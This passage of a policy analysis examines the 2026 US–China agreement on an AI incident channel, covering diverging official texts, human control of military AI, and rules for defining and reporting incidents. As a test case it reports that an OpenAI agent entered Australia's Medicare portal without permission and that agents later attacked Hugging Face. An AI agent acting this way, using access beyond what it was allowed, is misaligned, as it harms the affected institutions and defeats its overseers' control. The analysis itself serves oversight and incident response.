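It is harder to show that these meetings changed what governments did. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua expert who considered a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including joint exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Tsinghua CISS suggested starting with misuse by non-state actors. The September agreement included an incident channel, and Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue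 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The match is close, but Xi reportedly wanted a channel in 2023, and Mythos would have put hacking on the agenda anyway. Better evidence that the experts had influence would be an official crediting one of these meetings, or a distinctive phrase from an expert text appearing later in a government one. The experts' most useful contribution may come later, when officials have to agree on definitions and can borrow terms that people from both countries have already debated.

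### One agreement, two texts

Each government published its own account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September. The table compares the American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, with the English version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
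| Its status | The countries "established" it | The sides agree to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless while everyone knows what Trump means, but the term could cause trouble in a detailed rule. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to stay silent about an accident could claim that no such system was involved.

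The texts are nearly identical in substance, and neither defines an incident, names an office, sets a deadline or obliges anyone to use the channel. The Chinese list places AI seventh of eight outcomes. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

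Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

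Bessent gave the only detail the next day, in a television interview. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described two different rules. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A warship system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably break the first rule but not the second.

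The Chinese version was vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump said the leaders "didn't get into definitions", so they probably did not settle whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in the Czech article.

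Without definitions, it is hard to say what either side gave up. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and few generals would want a machine to start a major operation on its own. The narrow rule may therefore require nothing new. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

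Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States.

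The chip dispute had taken over the AI talks in Geneva, but in Shenzhen the leaders were able to promise to cooperate on AI safety despite that dispute. This is some progress, although they gave up little by making the promise.

By 4 December, neither government had publicly said that the incident channel was working. There was no public information on which offices would answer or whether anyone had sent a test message. The armed forces seemed to be further along in their talks. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But they had not finished the memorandum on preventing accidents that the leaders had wanted "as soon as possible", and differing views within the US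 administration had slowed it. Officials working on AI have much less experience, so ten weeks without a working channel is not strong evidence that either side has lost interest.

### What the two sides would have to settle

**What counts as an incident.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would catch a dangerous pattern before anyone was hurt, but it could also produce many notices about trivial intrusions. Limiting the channel to serious harm would keep messages rare enough for people to take each one seriously, but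 might exclude reports of near misses that could help prevent the next accident.

The governments could use both. Staff could exchange routine notices about unauthorised access and reserve urgent messages for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought the two presidents should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

The Treasury negotiated the channel for the United States, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to tracing an intruder through a computer network. Triolo suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety bodies or new regulators answer messages. In China, the foreign ministry led the 2024 talks with support from the internet regulator and the ministries for science and industry. Any of them could receive a message, but the recipient would need authority to question a company and to reply before the leadership had agreed on a position.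 Permanent staff would also make the channel less likely to end when the president changes, as the Geneva channel did.

A deadline for reporting an incident can run from the incident itself, from its discovery, or from the moment someone decides it is serious. The first would be unfair to an honest company, which can't report an incident before discovering it. The last lets a company postpone the deadline by putting off that decision. Discovery is probably the best of the three, if the rule also requires an early notice that staff can correct later.

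**What companies must tell their own government.** Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to it. Otherwise Washington might have no information to send Beijing. A 2025 California law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Most categories in the law's definition require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an agent's intrusion into a foreign website might not count if nobody was hurt. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule helps more when the intrusion is into a Chinese network than when a Chinese company's agent intrudes on a network elsewhere.

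**What to leave out.** A full incident report could help attackers by explaining how an AI agent got past a defence, or reveal what an unreleased model can do. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to the Los Angeles Times, so American companies would not want to send technical details to Beijing. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

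*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses each area of safety research by whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Joint work on a test for dangerous biological capabilities could be riskier, since a good set of questions and answers might teach someone how to make a weapon.

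By these standards, a common form for incident reports is easy to agree on. It could list the time, the systems affected, what the agent took or changed, whether it was still running, and whom to call. The method of entry could go only to the victim, with only the detail needed to close the gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* chose topics differently, by comparing more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and setting aside anything too sensitive. This comparison shows where the two sides already agree, which makes a topic easier to raise but does not make the information safe to share.

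### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. The Australian government received a report about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The case is a good test of what a notification rule can do, although a US–China channel would not have covered it.

No such rule could have kept the agent out. How much sooner Australia would have heard depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. Suppose a company had three days from discovery to tell its own government, which then had one day to tell the other country. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on day 5, Australia would have heard by day 9, 75 days earlier than it did. If OpenAI had not discovered it until day 78, Australia would have heard only two days earlier. A reporting deadline would work much better with a duty to monitor agents, because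 the deadline starts only when the company discovers a breach.

With an earlier warning, Australian officials could have closed the gap sooner, searched their records while the evidence was fresh, and looked for the same agent in other government systems. An enquiry into how the agent had got past access controls might also have led someone to tighten other controls before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, about three weeks after the Medicare breach. This is only a possibility, because the two incidents may have had different causes.

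The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's trigger if the portal had been Chinese or American, but it probably would not have met Chan's unless the agent had done serious damage. The choice of definition could therefore have mattered more than whether the deadline was one day or three.

If the portal had been Chinese, an American official could have called to say that a company's agent had acted on its own, but an intelligence agency caught spying could make the same claim. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS also warns that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

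A prompt notice is more believable than an excuse after discovery, because a spy would rarely want to reveal an intrusion that the victim might never find. Suppose Chinese investigators initially see an even chance that the intrusion was deliberate. They expect American spies to send a false accident notice within four days in 5 per cent of cases. How much they can learn from a notice, or from silence, then depends on how often Washington reports real accidents in time:

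| Share of real accidents that Washington reports in time | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate, after a notice | The same chance, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 51% |
| 80% | 6% | 83% |

The figures are invented, but they show why domestic reporting duties are so important. If companies rarely tell Washington about accidents, a notice is only mildly reassuring and silence is almost no evidence either way. If companies usually report, a notice is almost conclusive evidence of an accident, but an accident that goes unreported looks much more like an attack than it would without a reporting rule. Both sides would need a way to ask about an incident before drawing conclusions, and whoever answered would need evidence that the other side could check against its own records.

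### Why the two governments agreed

The US–China channel is not known to have carried a message, so it cannot yet have made either government more careful. The earlier talks may have helped a little, since Chinese officials who thought loss of control was an academic worry in 2024 were willing to plan for AI incidents in 2026. But several incidents had happened by then, and they probably changed more minds than the Geneva meeting did.

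Shared alarm explains the revival better. American officials gave it as their reason, and the administration's attitude changed within weeks of the news about Mythos. But the alarm had limits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that before the September summit, Trump had dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media had accused the head of Anthropic of fearmongering to help America. Concern led both governments to agree to a phone line, but there is no sign that either was worried enough to slow its companies down.

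Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the talks. This is plausible, since a government that feels safely ahead has less to fear from talking. But the effect of confidence is hard to separate from that of alarm, because Mythos caused both. It frightened officials in Washington and impressed Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", as a former State Department official told the Los Angeles Times. McGuire, however, thought China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, which would make it reluctant to accept limits that preserved the American lead.

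The trade bargain best explains the timing and the people involved. The Treasury secretary led the talks, the teams discussed AI alongside tariffs, and the leaders announced the results together. Xi also wants stable relations before a major party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times. But trade doesn't explain why the two sides chose AI incidents as a subject, since they could have kept to goods such as soybeans and aircraft. Most likely, alarm put the subject on the agenda, confidence made it acceptable in Washington, and the trade talks provided the occasion.

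A breakdown in those talks would be a useful test of the channel. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and officials still exchanged notices about AI incidents, that would show the channel did not depend on the bargain that produced it. If Beijing stopped answering, as it has done on military lines, the channel would look more like a by-product of good relations.
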